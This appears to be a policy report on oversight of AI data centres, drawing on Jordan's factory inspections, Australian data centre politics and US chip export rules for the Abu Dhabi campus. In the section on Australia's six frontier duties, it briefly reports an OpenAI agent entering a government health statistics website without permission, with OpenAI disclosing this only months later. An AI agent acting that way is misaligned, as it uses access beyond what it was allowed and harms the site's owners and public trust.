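- Foreign clothing brands could buy the reports on their suppliers.
- From 2017, the public could see which factories had failed on the most important points.

The government introduced public naming because it was a condition of a World Bank loan, according to Better Work's *Mandatory public compliance disclosures introduced for Jordan's factories* (2016).

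### What the inspectors found

Better Work Jordan's *Annual Report 2025* (2025) covers the programme's whole history. The table shows the share of inspected factories that broke the rules in each area.

| Problem | 2009 | 2014 | 2019 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coercion, such as keeping workers' passports | 73% | 8% | 1% | 5% |
| Unclear wage information or improper deductions | 73% | 39% | 47% | 29% |
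| Poor worker accommodation | 87% | 80% | 70% | 66% |
| Bullying and verbal abuse | 29% (2010) | No data | 17% | 47% |
| Restrictions on freedom of association | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The fall in coercion is the clearest success, although its size is uncertain. At most 20 factories took part in 2009. Better Work's *Jordan Impact Brief* reports a 19% improvement by 2013, which left 11% of factories in breach. That implies a starting figure of 25% to 30%, far below 73%. But workers' answers support the general trend. In 2012, 94% said they controlled their own passports, up 19 percentage points in two years. A Tufts University study, summarised in Better Work's *Progress and Potential* (2016), also found that factories became less likely to use coercion the longer they stayed in the programme.

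Factories made much slower progress on accommodation, which costs money to improve, and none on freedom of association. Every factory failed that test because Jordanian law permits only a single union structure. Neither managers nor inspectors could change the law.

Inspectors also missed things that are hard to see on a visit. Over the years they formally documented only two cases of sexual harassment, while more than 18% of workers reported concerns about it in surveys. The programme learned of three more cases in 2024 through other channels. Inspectors at a data centre would similarly find it hard to see what the chips are computing.

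### Did publishing the results help?

Robertson tested whether public naming improved conditions by comparing two sets of questions within the same factories. Inspectors asked about 28 critical issues whose results would become public, and about many others whose results would not. If naming worked, compliance should have improved more on the critical issues. Comparing factories before and after naming began would not have separated its effect from that of other changes, such as changes in demand for clothing.

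Compliance rose by about 4.6 percentage points in data from 534 factory visits. The result held when Robertson allowed for differences between factories, their location and size, and changes over time. Compliance was also one or two points higher at factories that supplied brands with a reputation to protect.

The comparison has two weaknesses. Factories started out worse on the critical issues, so they had more room to improve. Managers may also have moved their effort from the unpublished questions to the published ones, which would make naming look more effective than it was. But compliance on the unpublished questions didn't change significantly, so there is little sign that managers neglected them.

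Evidence from Cambodia supports the same conclusion. Ang, Brown and colleagues studied garment factories there after a similar programme stopped publishing individual factories' results. Compliance kept improving, but more slowly.

Another comparison within Jordan shows how much the customers mattered. In 2018 the programme expanded to plastics, chemical and engineering factories that could export to the EU on easier terms. Few of these factories had international buyers, and Better Work Jordan reports that they were slow to fix problems. Their managers had access to the same advice as the garment factories but had less to lose by ignoring it.

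Jordan's garment industry grew while its factories were being monitored. Between 2009 and 2024 its exports rose from $836 million to $2.4 billion, and the number of workers in registered factories almost doubled. Duty-free access to the American market probably explains most of that growth, and factory owners evidently thought the access was worth being inspected for.

### When the money ran out

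Better Work Jordan depended on foreign donors. They included the US Department of Labor, Canada and the EU, according to the department's *Interim Evaluation Report*. A funding cut ended the programme's operations in June 2025, and Better Work (2025) announced that it no longer had staff in the country.

The timing was bad because in 2024 the inspectors had found more cases of forced labour, including confiscated documents, and serious abuses in several small factories in Aqaba. The share of factories exceeding the overtime limit also rose from 27% to 53% in a year as orders recovered.

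Jordan has kept some of what the programme built. The labour ministry has a unit trained in the programme's methods, and in 2024 government inspectors carried out almost half of the factory assessments on their own. The ministry says in *Ministry of Labour Affirms Continuation of "Better Work" Program* that the programme will continue. But the ministry also wants the industry to grow, and it no longer works alongside foreign inspectors who would notice if it became lenient.

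A government that wants permanent oversight of data centres should therefore settle who pays for it. A fee on each site, based on its power capacity, would be more reliable than a grant that another government can cancel. Companies would pay for their own inspectors, but the money should go through the state so that no company could choose an inspector or threaten to stop paying one.

### Trying out new rules in Shenzhen

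Some governments have used a zone to test a rule before applying it to the whole country. China's 1982 constitution made urban land state property and prohibited anyone from selling or leasing land. In December 1987 Shenzhen nevertheless auctioned the right to use a plot of land for a fixed period. The following April, China's legislature amended the constitution to allow the transfer of land-use rights, and other cities built their property markets on these rights.

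A zone was useful here because a mistake would have affected only one city. Officials could also observe real buyers and prices before deciding on a national law. The experiment loosened the rules, which investors welcomed. Companies would be less eager to join a test of stricter rules, so a government would need to offer them something in return, as Jordan's trade agreement did.

An AI Growth Zone could be a test of this kind. A government unsure how to inspect a cluster of 100,000 chips could try several methods at one site, learn which disrupt the tenant's work, and then write a rule for every large data centre. But it would have to plan that wider rule from the start, because developers could avoid duties that applied only in the zone.

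### Separating the promoter from the inspector

Jordan's and Bangladesh's zones differ most in who checks on the companies. Jordan's inspectors worked for or alongside an international programme, and nobody judged them by how many factories they attracted. BEPZA, Bangladesh's zone authority, has to both attract investors and supervise them.

The same arrangement exists in countries with stronger institutions, such as Costa Rica, where the agency that promotes exports and investment is also the lead agency for free trade zones. The risk is smaller there because customs officers have their own legal power to inspect companies, and a company that breaks the rules can lose its benefits. An agency can promote zones without doing much harm as long as another body can inspect the sites and records.

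In the World Bank's study, whether a zone's regulator was independent made little difference to the zone's growth. This gives governments little reason to worry that an independent regulator would put investors off. The study measured economic activity, not the quality of oversight, so it can't show whether independent regulators are better at their job.

In Britain, the AI Growth Zones have a Delivery Unit and account managers whose job is to get data centres built. They would be poorly placed to decide whether a developer had broken a security duty, because withdrawing the developer's benefits would count as a failure of their own work. The AI Security Institute or the National Cyber Security Centre would be a better judge if the zone's terms gave it access to the site and records.

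Independent inspectors still need someone to act on what they find. In Jordan, brands could move their orders elsewhere, and the United States could restrict access to its market. American officials also kept a public list of goods made with forced or child labour, and removed Jordanian garments from it in 2016 after conditions improved. These pressures gave factory owners reasons to care about the inspectors' reports. Investors in BEPZA's zones have had fewer such reasons, though the new trade agreement could change that.

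### Why data centres are different

Factory owners in Jordan accepted inspection because they wanted access to the American market, which the US government controlled. A data centre developer waiting for a grid connection is in a similar position, but only until its site is connected, whereas the factories needed market access every year. An annual benefit, such as the British electricity discount, is closer to the Jordanian model but is worth far less to a developer than a grid connection.

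Data centres are easier to oversee than factories in some ways. Jordan's inspectors had to cover 97 factories, some of them small and obscure. A country might have only five or ten frontier data centres, so it could keep inspectors at each one permanently. Chips are also easier to record than clothing because they have serial numbers, arrive through customs and stay in the building for years. A register like Colombia's, which shows what is in a zone at any moment, would be cheap to run for a single campus.

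Having so few companies also weakens the government's position. Jordan could close one bad factory and lose about 1% of the industry. If Britain closed a 500 MW campus, it would lose a large part of its national AI capacity, and the developer would know that. A threat to close the site would therefore be less credible than a threat to impose a smaller penalty.

Data centres also employ few people, which removes a source of evidence that was valuable in Jordan. More than 80,000 people worked in the garment factories, and their answers in surveys revealed abuses that inspectors had missed. The campus in Blyth is expected to have about 400 permanent jobs, mostly in maintenance and security. The engineers who know what a model is being trained to do may work in another country. Whistleblower protection would have to cover them too, which a zone permit can't easily do.

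Regulators would also need to take more care when naming companies publicly. A company that reads about locked dormitories at its supplier can put pressure on that supplier, and the publicity does the workers little harm. But a regulator that announced a data centre had weak protection for model weights would be telling thieves where to look. It should keep the details of security flaws private until the data centre's operator has fixed them, though it could safely publish that an operator had refused an inspection.

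The greatest difference is in how the product leaves the zone. American customs officers can stop clothing from Jordan at the port, but a model trained in a zone can leave by cable in minutes, and users abroad can reach it without any copy crossing the border. A foreign government that objects to how a company trained a model can't stop it at customs, though it could still restrict sales of the model to its citizens, as the EU can under the AI Act.

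## Do governments loosen their rules to attract data centres?

Governments compete hard for data centres, but mostly with tax breaks and quick decisions. In 2026 several tightened their rules on power, water and land, usually because residents objected. There is little sign of governments relaxing rules on AI models to win a data centre, partly because few have such rules. The nearest case is Australia, which has considered loosening its copyright law so that companies will train models there.

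### A game with two governments

Suppose governments A and B want the same data centre, which would be worth £100 million to whichever hosts it. Each could require the developer to report large training runs, which would be worth £30 million to the host and cost the developer £10 million. The sites are otherwise identical, so the developer chooses the one without the requirement. If the terms are the same, it chooses at random.

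| Expected gain, £ million | B keeps the condition | B drops it |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps the condition | A 65, B 65 | A 0, B 100 |
| A drops it | A 100, B 0 | A 50, B 50 |

If B keeps the condition, A can keep it too and have an even chance of £130 million, or drop it and get £100 million for certain. If B drops the condition, A gets nothing unless it does the same. A therefore does better by dropping the condition whatever B does, and B is in the same position. If both drop it, they get £50 million each on average, compared with £65 million each if both keep it.

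The result changes if powered sites are scarce. Suppose two developers are looking for a site and each government has enough electricity for only one. If A keeps the condition and B drops it, both developers prefer B, but B can power only one. The other goes to A and accepts the condition, so A gets £130 million and B gets £100 million. Neither government gains by dropping the condition, provided the project is still profitable under the condition and no third country has a site ready.

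A government that offers faster sites can also impose conditions with less risk of losing developers. By the earlier estimate, opening a 500 MW site a year sooner is worth about $2.9 billion to a developer with chips waiting. A condition costing 3% of the site's capital cost, or about $520 million, wouldn't send that developer to a country where the site would open a year later.

A shared minimum also works in the game. If a treaty or a national law obliges A and B to keep the condition, each can expect £65 million instead of £50 million. But a third government outside the agreement could undercut them both, and A and B would still compete over everything the minimum didn't cover.

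The simple game also leaves out subsidies. If a government keeps the condition and pays the developer £10 million to compensate, it is still £20 million better off than if it had dropped the condition. Oates and Schwab (1988), in *Economic Competition among Jurisdictions*, used similar reasoning to argue that competing governments can still choose sensible environmental standards.

That reasoning is weaker for AI, because the host gets only part of the benefit of regulating it. People near a data centre suffer from its noise and water use, so their government has a reason to care. If someone steals a dangerous model, most of the victims may live elsewhere. Suppose only £5 million of the condition's £30 million benefit goes to the host. The host would lose money by paying a developer £10 million to accept it, even though the world as a whole would gain. In theory, competition should therefore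 threaten rules on AI models more than rules on buildings.

### What happened in other industries

The evidence that governments compete on taxes is strong. *Do Countries Compete over Corporate Tax Rates?* (Devereux, Lockwood and Redoano, 2008) studied 21 wealthy countries between 1982 and 1999. When other countries cut their average tax rate by one percentage point, a country tended to cut its own by about 0.7 points.

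Tax breaks seem to change fewer decisions than governments hope. In *"But For" Percentages for Economic Development Incentives*, Bartik (2018) reviewed 30 studies of American business incentives and estimated that a typical incentive changes the location decisions of 2% to 25% of the companies that receive it. The rest would have chosen the same location anyway, so the government gained nothing by giving up that revenue.

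Governments also compete on labour standards. Davies and Vadlamannati (2013), in *A Race to the Bottom in Labor Standards?*, used data on labour rights in 135 countries from 1985 to 2002. They tested whether a country's score depended on a weighted average of other countries' scores, and found that standards tended to fall together. The link was stronger for enforcement than for the laws themselves, and strongest among countries whose standards were already weak. A government can leave a law unchanged but enforce it less, as in some special economic zones. However, standards in many countries can also fall together for other reasons, such as a recession, and these are hard to rule out completely.

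Strict rules sometimes spread instead, which the political scientist David Vogel called the "California effect" in *Trading Up* (1995). California set stricter limits on car exhaust than the rest of the United States, and carmakers met them so they could sell cars there. German manufacturers that already built cleaner cars for the American market then had less to fear from strict limits at home, and some supported them. Vogel relied on case studies, which show how the process works but not how often it happens.

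Greenhill, Mosley and Prakash (2009) looked for the same effect in *Trade-Based Diffusion of Labor Rights*, using data on 90 developing countries from 1986 to 2002. Countries that exported to places with strong labour laws tended to have stronger labour laws themselves, but the effect was weaker for actual workplace practices. Together with Davies and Vadlamannati's findings, this suggests that a government under pressure from both investors and customers may pass a good law and enforce it badly.

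The California effect depends on what a rule covers. California could apply its exhaust limits to any car sold there, wherever it was built. A limit on factory noise would have given carmakers a reason to build in another state. Most terms for data centre zones resemble the noise limit, while the EU's AI Act resembles the exhaust limits because it applies to models sold in Europe.

### American tax exemptions

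American states compete for data centres mainly by exempting servers and other equipment from sales tax. More than 30 states do this. *Cloudy with a Loss of Spending Control* (2025), a report by the subsidy-tracking group Good Jobs First, found that at least ten states were each losing over $100 million a year. Texas raised its estimate of the exemption's cost for one year from $130 million to $1 billion within 23 months.

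Virginia, which has more data centres than any other state, gave up $928 million in tax revenue through its data centre exemption in the 2023 financial year, according to *Data Centers in Virginia* (2024) by JLARC, the state legislature's audit commission. In 2019 JLARC estimated that 90% of the investment by companies using the exemption would not have come to Virginia without it. That is far above Bartik's range, but data centres spend much more on taxable equipment than most businesses, and many can serve their customers from another state.

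A state could ask for strong protection of models in exchange for a sales tax exemption and still leave the developer better off. At the Abilene campus in Texas, servers and networking would make up about two thirds of the $31.2 billion capital cost. At Northern Virginia's 6% sales tax rate, an exemption for that equipment would save the developer about $1.25 billion, and more whenever it replaced its chips. A security duty costing 3% of the campus's capital cost would come to about $940 million, which is less than the initial saving.

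To qualify for Virginia's tax exemption, a company normally has to invest at least $150 million and create 50 jobs, but it doesn't have to disclose who trains models on its equipment. States have competed by taxing data centres less, and the exemptions themselves change no safety or environmental rule. A state that ended its exemption alone would still risk losing projects to its neighbours, as in the game.

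### Singapore's pause and Johor's boom

Singapore tightened its rules on data centres while its neighbour did not. It stopped approving new ones in 2019, when data centres used about 7% of its electricity. In 2022 it began accepting proposals again, but it offered only a small amount of capacity and made developers compete for it on energy efficiency and economic value. It awarded about 80 MW in total to four operators in 2023. In December 2025 it opened a second round for at least 200 MW, with tougher energy requirements.

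Meanwhile, developers went to Johor, the Malaysian state just across the water. Johor had about 10 MW of data centres in 2021, and by 2024 it had more than 1 GW, counting sites still planned or under construction. Some of this growth would have happened anyway, because Johor has cheaper land and power and demand was rising everywhere. But much of the computing that Singapore turned away could move a few kilometres and still serve the same customers.

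Singapore could impose its conditions because companies still wanted its few available megawatts, as in the game with scarce sites. A place that benefits from a neighbour's strict rules can run short of the same resources, and Johor then became more selective too. In 2024 the state set up a committee to vet data centres, and within months the committee had turned down about 30% of applications, largely over power and water.

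### A national minimum in Australia

Australia has tried to set a shared minimum for its states and territories. In July 2026, Albanese, Ayres and Charlton, in *AI in Australia's interests*, promised national standards for large data centres. Operators would have to pay for their own new power supply and their full share of connection costs, cut their power use when the grid needed it, and use water efficiently. The ministers said they would do this "without undercutting conditions" and also promised faster approvals.

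Later that month, Queensland and the Northern Territory opposed most of these proposals, as well as the idea of a single set of national rules. Stan (2026), in *Queensland and NT reject Australia's data centre energy rules*, reported that the plan needed the support of every state and territory, so either government could block it. But the federal energy minister, Chris Bowen, said the federal government would override the two if they refused, according to InDaily Queensland's *Labor to fight Queensland's 'let it rip' approach on AI data centres* (2026).

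The governments reached a compromise on 26 August. They agreed to develop mandatory standards on energy, water, land use and skills, which the federal government intends to make law in early 2027, according to w.media's *Australia agrees national data centre framework, but energy rules remain open* (2026). Michael West Media's *PM backs down on renewables mandate for data centres* (2026) quotes Prime Minister Anthony Albanese as saying he didn't want "eight different systems operating around the country" while Australia was attracting investment.

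Australia's prime minister gave way on renewable energy to get agreement on national rules for data centres. The rules will not force Queensland and the Northern Territory to require renewable energy, according to Information Age's *PM gives ground on data centre renewable energy plan*. A shared minimum that needs every government's consent is likely to be only as strict as the most reluctant government will accept.

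The two governments had another motive for their resistance, although it looks like the race in the game. *Nine governments, one rulebook*, by the law firm Clayton Utz, notes that both own power stations. Queensland's premier, David Crisafulli, defended the state's position by saying "we own distribution, transmission, generation", according to Kyabram Free Press' *We have buy in*. A state that sells electricity from coal and gas would want data centres to buy it even if no other state were competing for them.

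*Five decisions that will define Australia's AI future*, by the law firm Corrs Chambers Westgarth, describes the national plan as streamlined approvals in exchange for mandatory sustainability conditions. The plan therefore resembles a fast-tracked zone that covers the whole country. Clayton Utz expects governments to enforce the conditions by refusing a grid connection to any data centre that doesn't comply. The company that runs the transmission network in New South Wales already enforces several of the proposed duties this way. A developer can't avoid that check by moving to the next town, though it could still build abroad.

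### The Western Downs freeze

Australia's largest proposed data centre soon tested Queensland's enthusiasm. The Western Downs Digital Park, about 250 km west of Brisbane, would have four data centre buildings on 725 hectares of farmland and cost around A$32 billion. The Singaporean company Zerra DC is developing it, and Anthropic signed a lease there in September 2026. The planned computing load is 1.44 GW, according to *Queensland pauses Anthropic-anchored data centre decision until 2027* (Constantin, 2026). Australia's operating data centres have a combined capacity of about 1.6 GW.

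In mid-September, both the state government and the local council wanted the project to go "full steam ahead", as The Queenslander's *Boom or bust?* (2026) put it. But of the 598 submissions the council received on the application, 595 objected or asked for a delay, two supported it and one was neutral, according to EconoTimes' *Queensland Data Center Plan Draws 595 Objections or Delay Requests* (2026). Residents' main concerns were water, power and housing.

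The federal environment regulator cleared the project on 25 November. Sean (2026), in *Western Downs Data Centre Clears Federal Check, Council Next*, calculates that this took 58 days. The regulator only had to decide whether the project was likely to do significant harm to things that national environmental law protects, such as threatened species and important wetlands. Its decision therefore provides little information about the electricity supply and none about AI.

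Two days later, Queensland's deputy premier, Jarrod Bleijie, ordered the council to delay its decision by 60 business days, into 2027. In his direction, he mentioned the project's social, economic and environmental effects, including on electricity and water, according to The Queenslander's *Pause for largest proposed data centre amid backlash* (2026). A petition against the data centre had gathered almost 25,000 signatures since August.

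In about four months, Queensland went from resisting national rules to freezing the country's biggest data centre project. The game can't explain this, because it assumes the benefit of hosting stays the same. In Queensland the political benefit fell as opposition grew, so the government had less reason to make things easy for the developer.

The freeze may not lead to stricter rules. Queensland is finalising rules that would require developers to show community support but would also move approvals from local councils to the state. A state government that wants investment could then approve a project that a council would have refused. Bleijie still describes Queensland as "open for business", and the developer and Anthropic welcomed his decision.

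### Residents against data centres

Australian opposition goes beyond Queensland. In September the property company Goodman abandoned a A$1.2 billion data centre in Sydney after local protests, and developers have shelved or paused several others this year, according to Constantin. The conflict began earlier in the United States, where the research project Data Center Watch estimated that local opposition blocked $18 billion of projects and delayed another $46 billion between May 2024 and March 2025. In August 2025 the city of St. Charles, Missouri, banned new data centres for a year.

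A pause on new data centres often ends with new conditions. Ireland's grid operator had largely stopped offering connections to new data centres around Dublin because data centres were using a growing share of the country's electricity, which reached 22% in 2024. In December 2025 the energy regulator adopted a policy that allows new connections, but developers have to provide generation or storage to match their demand and get most of their power from new Irish renewables. Singapore also moved from a pause to conditions on energy.

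National governments have responded by trying to take decisions away from local ones. Britain lets developers of large data centres apply to a minister instead of the council. Australia's federal government threatened to override Queensland, while Queensland was planning to take powers from its own councils. The more local government is sometimes the more lenient one. Queensland wanted looser energy rules than the federal government did, and the Western Downs council had favoured the project before its residents objected.

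Moratoria make sites scarcer, which could help a government that wants to oversee AI. But developers can meet residents' demands on electricity, water and noise without revealing anything about their models, or build where residents have less say, such as in the Gulf states.

### Has any government competed over AI rules?

None of Queensland's reasons for freezing Western Downs concerned the models Anthropic might train or run there. Bleijie mentioned "data sovereignty", but that is about who controls data. The federal government's plans deal with models more directly. PM&C's *Getting it right* (2026), a consultation paper published in September, has separate chapters on requirements for large data centres and on conditions for AI training.

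The data centre requirements would apply to sites of 30 MW or more. Companies that train large models in Australia would have to meet binding safety and security standards and report certain AI incidents to the federal authorities, according to International Business Times' *Australia Moves to Legislate Mandatory AI Infrastructure Standards* (2026). This goes further than the terms of the British zones or the EU's proposed ones.

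The same government worries that asking too much will drive investment away. Albanese said that trying to legislate for every risk "only creates the risk of Australia missing out on investment altogether". The prime minister's department, PM&C, writes that Australia "cannot afford to forgo data centre investment". These statements show that fear of losing investment affects how the government thinks about rules for training, though they don't show that it dropped a particular safety rule.

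That fear has come closest to changing a rule in copyright law. Australia has no broad exemption that lets companies train models on copyrighted material, while the United States, the EU, Singapore and Japan all allow it to some extent, according to The Strategist's *Data centres are Australia’s chance to shape AI’s future*. In July the government promised that no company should train on Australian creative works without the artist's control. By September it was considering whether to let AI companies use copyrighted Australian material, according to Information Age's *'Matter of urgency'* (2026).

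Jenna Priestley, an official in the Attorney-General's Department, told a parliamentary committee that copyright was the "key concern" of frontier AI companies. She said her department was looking for a way to attract their investment and so gain more leverage over how they pay artists. Under the proposals, AI companies would have to reach financial deals with a substantial number of rights holders. Many artists say the existing law is adequate and want companies to reach agreements with all rights holders.

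A subsidy might not solve the companies' problem. The Strategist argues that they could afford an Australian licence but fear the precedent. If a company pays for training data in Australia, it concedes that a market for such data exists, which could weaken its defence in American copyright cases. If this is right, the law would be the obstacle, and a government that wanted the investment would be under more pressure to change it.

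The strict law also protects artists less than it seems to, because companies can train on Australian works in another country. Priestley said that Australian rights holders now have "very limited control and payment". If the proposals led to real payments, artists might be better off under the looser rule. Even so, the government has been reconsidering a rule on training because companies would otherwise train elsewhere, which is the mechanism in the game. That rule, though, concerns training data rather than model safety.

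On safety, Australia has moved the other way. On 10 November it announced six duties for frontier AI companies, according to EconoTimes' *Australia Plans Six Safety Duties for Frontier AI Firms Seeking to Operate* (2026). Companies would have to:

- maintain security controls while they develop and deploy models
- manage serious risks from their models
- allow independent evaluations
- report incidents quickly
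- publish their safety and security frameworks
- follow updated standards as the technology changes.

A new Australian regulator could impose significant penalties, but the government hasn't said how large they would be or when it will introduce the law. White reports in *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations* that the plan was a response to an incident in June, when an OpenAI agent got into a government health statistics website without permission. OpenAI told the government only months later. The plan had nothing to do with where companies build data centres.

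Competition for data centres would affect these rules differently, because developers can avoid some of them by moving.

| Australian rule | Who has to comply | How a developer could avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| National data centre standards (planned) | Operators of sites of 30 MW or more | Build abroad |
| Conditions for AI training (proposed) | Companies that train large models in Australia | Train abroad |
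| Copyright law | Companies that train in Australia on copyrighted works | Train abroad |
| Six frontier duties (planned) | Frontier companies that operate in Australia | Leave the Australian market |

The frontier duties are the least exposed to pressure to loosen rules, because a company that moved its data centre to another country would still have to comply if it wanted Australian customers. Carmakers likewise had to meet California's emissions limits to sell cars there. Australia is a much smaller market than the United States or the EU, so a company might leave the market if the duties were expensive. But large developers already have similar duties under the EU's AI Act, so complying in Australia should add little to the cost.

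The conditions for training are under more pressure to loosen, because a company can train a model in Texas and still serve Australians with it. Some officials nevertheless see training in Australia as a way to gain influence. Abigail Bradshaw, who heads the country's cyber intelligence agency, told the parliamentary committee that her agency now learns about dangerous AI behaviour "largely through media reporting and voluntary conversations". She suggested that Australia could require companies to give the government early access to their newest models. Hosting a data centre does not provide this access automatically, so the government would need to write it into law or an agreement before the companies came.

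The Strategist's *Compensating creators while unlocking AI training in Australia* proposes a permit for AI training. A company would pay a fee, let Australian rights holders opt out, meet the government's expectations for data centres and accept other conditions in the national interest. In return, it would receive legal certainty on copyright and help getting electricity sooner.

This permit would go to the company that trains the model, so the government could bind that company directly instead of through a chain of contracts. The company would also need the copyright protection for as long as it kept training in Australia, whereas it has to obtain a grid connection only once. Countries that already allow training on copyrighted material have little further copyright protection to offer.

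The United States is the other possible example of a government loosening AI rules to attract data centres, but it is weak evidence of a race between countries. President Trump dropped the duties to protect and evaluate models on federal land, but he did so to speed up building, and the duties had never applied on private land.

Australia's plans for frontier developers don't seem to have driven Anthropic away so far. About three weeks after the government announced the six duties, Anthropic and Zerra DC were still praising the Western Downs as a location for AI data centres, according to The Queenslander. Moving the data centre abroad wouldn't have freed Anthropic from the duties unless it also gave up its Australian customers.

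## Who governs a zone that depends on another country's chips?

The host government controls the zone's land and electricity, but the country that exports the chips decides who may receive them. In Abu Dhabi, where OpenAI and its partners are building one of the largest AI campuses outside the United States, the American government has used this power mainly to keep chips away from China. It has not published any requirement to test models or report training runs there. In July 2026 it gave up some of that power by letting the main companies on the campus import chips without a licence.

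American export law covers Nvidia's advanced chips wherever a customer wants to install them. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the licensing system. A developer with land, power and finished buildings can't open an AI data centre until BIS approves the chip exports, and it needs approval again when it replaces the chips, perhaps every four years.

### The campus in Abu Dhabi

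The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) describes a planned 5 GW campus on ten square miles. Its first part is Stargate UAE, a 1 GW cluster. The National's *Stargate UAE's first phase to be completed in third quarter of 2026* (2025) reported a promise that the first phase, two buildings with 200 MW or 4% of the campus's planned capacity, would be ready by September 2026. In mid-November, Epoch AI still recorded no working capacity there.

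Control over Stargate UAE is split between Emirati and American companies. Converge Digest's *Stargate UAE* names the builder and operators, and Epoch AI identifies the likely owner of the chips.

| Role at Stargate UAE | Who has it | Government with the most direct control |
|---|---|---|
| Land and power | Emirati authorities and companies | UAE |
| Buildings | Khazna, part of the Emirati AI company G42 | UAE |
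| Supply of chips | Nvidia | United States |
| Ownership of chips | Probably G42 | UAE, within American export rules |
| Operation | OpenAI and Oracle | United States |
| Training and running models | OpenAI | United States |

The UAE has considerable control over the site. The full campus could draw electricity equal to a quarter of the country's current demand, according to *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (Zanon, 2026). Emirati police could also enter the buildings, regardless of any contract between American companies.

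War has made the campus harder to plan and may make it harder to inspect. Iran began firing missiles and drones at Gulf states in early 2026, damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE, and named Stargate UAE as a possible target. According to a Reuters report in the Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), the first phase will probably continue on the original site, while the rest will become a network of data centres across the country. Officials are considering building some of these underground and putting those with the most sensitive data, such as military data, inside mountains. G42 said work was progressing as planned.

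Inspectors would lose much of the advantage of a single campus if the UAE split the campus across many sites. Satellites would also reveal less about a data centre inside a mountain, although it would still need to release its heat somewhere.

### Approving foreign data centres

BIS traditionally decided on exports one licence at a time. In October 2024 it extended its "validated end user" scheme, previously used for civilian factories in China and India, to foreign data centres. Under the scheme, BIS vets a data centre once, and suppliers can then ship chips to it without a separate licence for each order.

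An operator that wants this status must disclose its owners and its current and expected customers. It must also describe its physical security, cybersecurity and supply chain, agree to report to BIS, and let American officials review the site. Officials from several departments assess the application and can ask the host government for assurances. These requirements cover much of what a government would need to oversee the hardware, but the operator doesn't have to disclose training runs or have any model tested.

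In January 2025 the Biden administration added a worldwide system of chip export controls, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the diffusion rule. Eighteen close allies could import chips with few limits, while China and other countries under American arms embargoes could get almost none. Most other countries, including the UAE and Saudi Arabia, could each import about 50,000 H100-equivalents through 2027 under ordinary licences.

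Companies with validated status could exceed that limit. A local company could have up to about 320,000 H100-equivalents in one country by the end of 2027. A large American cloud company could put up to 7% of its AI compute in any one of these countries if it kept at least half in the United States. All validated companies had to meet security standards. The rule also put the weights of the largest closed models under export control for the first time.

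Epoch AI projects that Stargate UAE will have 2 million H100-equivalents, which is 40 times the ordinary national limit and six times the limit for a validated local company. American cloud companies could have supplied some of the difference from their own allowances, but the campus would have needed a very different ownership structure.

BIS announced on 13 May 2025 that it would not enforce the diffusion rule. Companies would have had to start complying on 15 May, the day President Trump and the UAE's president unveiled the Abu Dhabi campus.

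BIS also promised to replace the diffusion rule, but in July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress that the administration no longer planned to, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026). The United States now negotiates with individual countries. That lets it ask each one for something specific, though the diffusion rule had the advantage of public terms.

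### From licences to a list of approved companies

Semafor's *Massive Stargate UAE data center takes shape* (2025) reported in October that construction in the UAE was under way while American export rules remained undefined. Epoch AI estimates that the first 200 MW will cost $7.6 billion. If a third of that goes on land, buildings and power equipment, as in Epoch's general cost model, the developers were committing about $2.5 billion to a site that would be useless without chips. BIS therefore had a much stronger bargaining position than the British government had in the North East zone.

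BIS used that position in November 2025. It let G42 buy chips equivalent to up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s, on condition that the company met "rigorous security and reporting requirements", according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*. If each GB300 matches 2.5 H100s, that would be about a third of the compute that Epoch AI expects in the first two buildings. BIS could have checked how G42 handled those chips before approving more.

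The current rules are much looser. Since 10 July 2026, under the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026), these recipients in the UAE have needed no licence for advanced AI chips:

- government agencies, including the armed forces but excluding state-owned companies
- G42 and its cloud business Core42, until 6 April 2027
- Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI, along with their subsidiaries.

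A shipment still needs a licence unless its final recipient and every end user are on the list. The rule sets no limit on the number of chips and no specific security standard for the data centres that receive them.

BIS attached the November conditions to a licence, and it can't impose conditions that way once a company no longer needs a licence. Other agreements may still bind the companies. Morgan Lewis notes that some Emirati companies built security and anti-smuggling systems to satisfy earlier approvals, and expects American officials to use these systems as a guide when they judge other applicants. The governments could also have agreed on unpublished security duties.

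A company can apply to BIS to join the list. The Secretary of Commerce then has 30 days to decide, after consulting the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser. The rule doesn't mention the Defense or Energy Departments, which normally help to review export licences. In *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026), a former Commerce official said the new arrangement leaves no room for debate within the administration.

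The expiry date gives BIS another chance to bargain with G42 and Core42. To stay on the list, both have to "become US companies" by 6 April or apply again. Morgan Lewis points out that the rule doesn't define that phrase. A new parent company in Delaware might be enough, or BIS might expect American owners and managers. If the approval lapsed, G42 would need licences for new chips, but the ones already in Abu Dhabi would keep working.

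### Checking where the chips are

BIS has export control officers in the UAE and works with local authorities to stop smuggling. The officers can look for missing hardware, but a Chinese company may be able to rent chips instead of smuggling them.

For that reason, the 2025 agreement between the two governments also covers customers. The Department of Commerce says the campus's compute is reserved for large American cloud companies and "approved cloud service providers". The two governments promised to strengthen know-your-customer checks, but they didn't publish the rules for approving a provider or say who audits the checks. According to a legal briefing on Mondaq, BIS confirmed in May 2026 that a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China needs a licence to receive advanced chips in any country, including the UAE.

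Congress may soon pass a law requiring verification of where exported chips are. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that, as of 4 December, congressional leaders had agreed to include three chip bills, including the Chip Security Act, in the annual defence bill. Congress had not yet passed the package. Politico called the support of Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, a "significant endorsement", as quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

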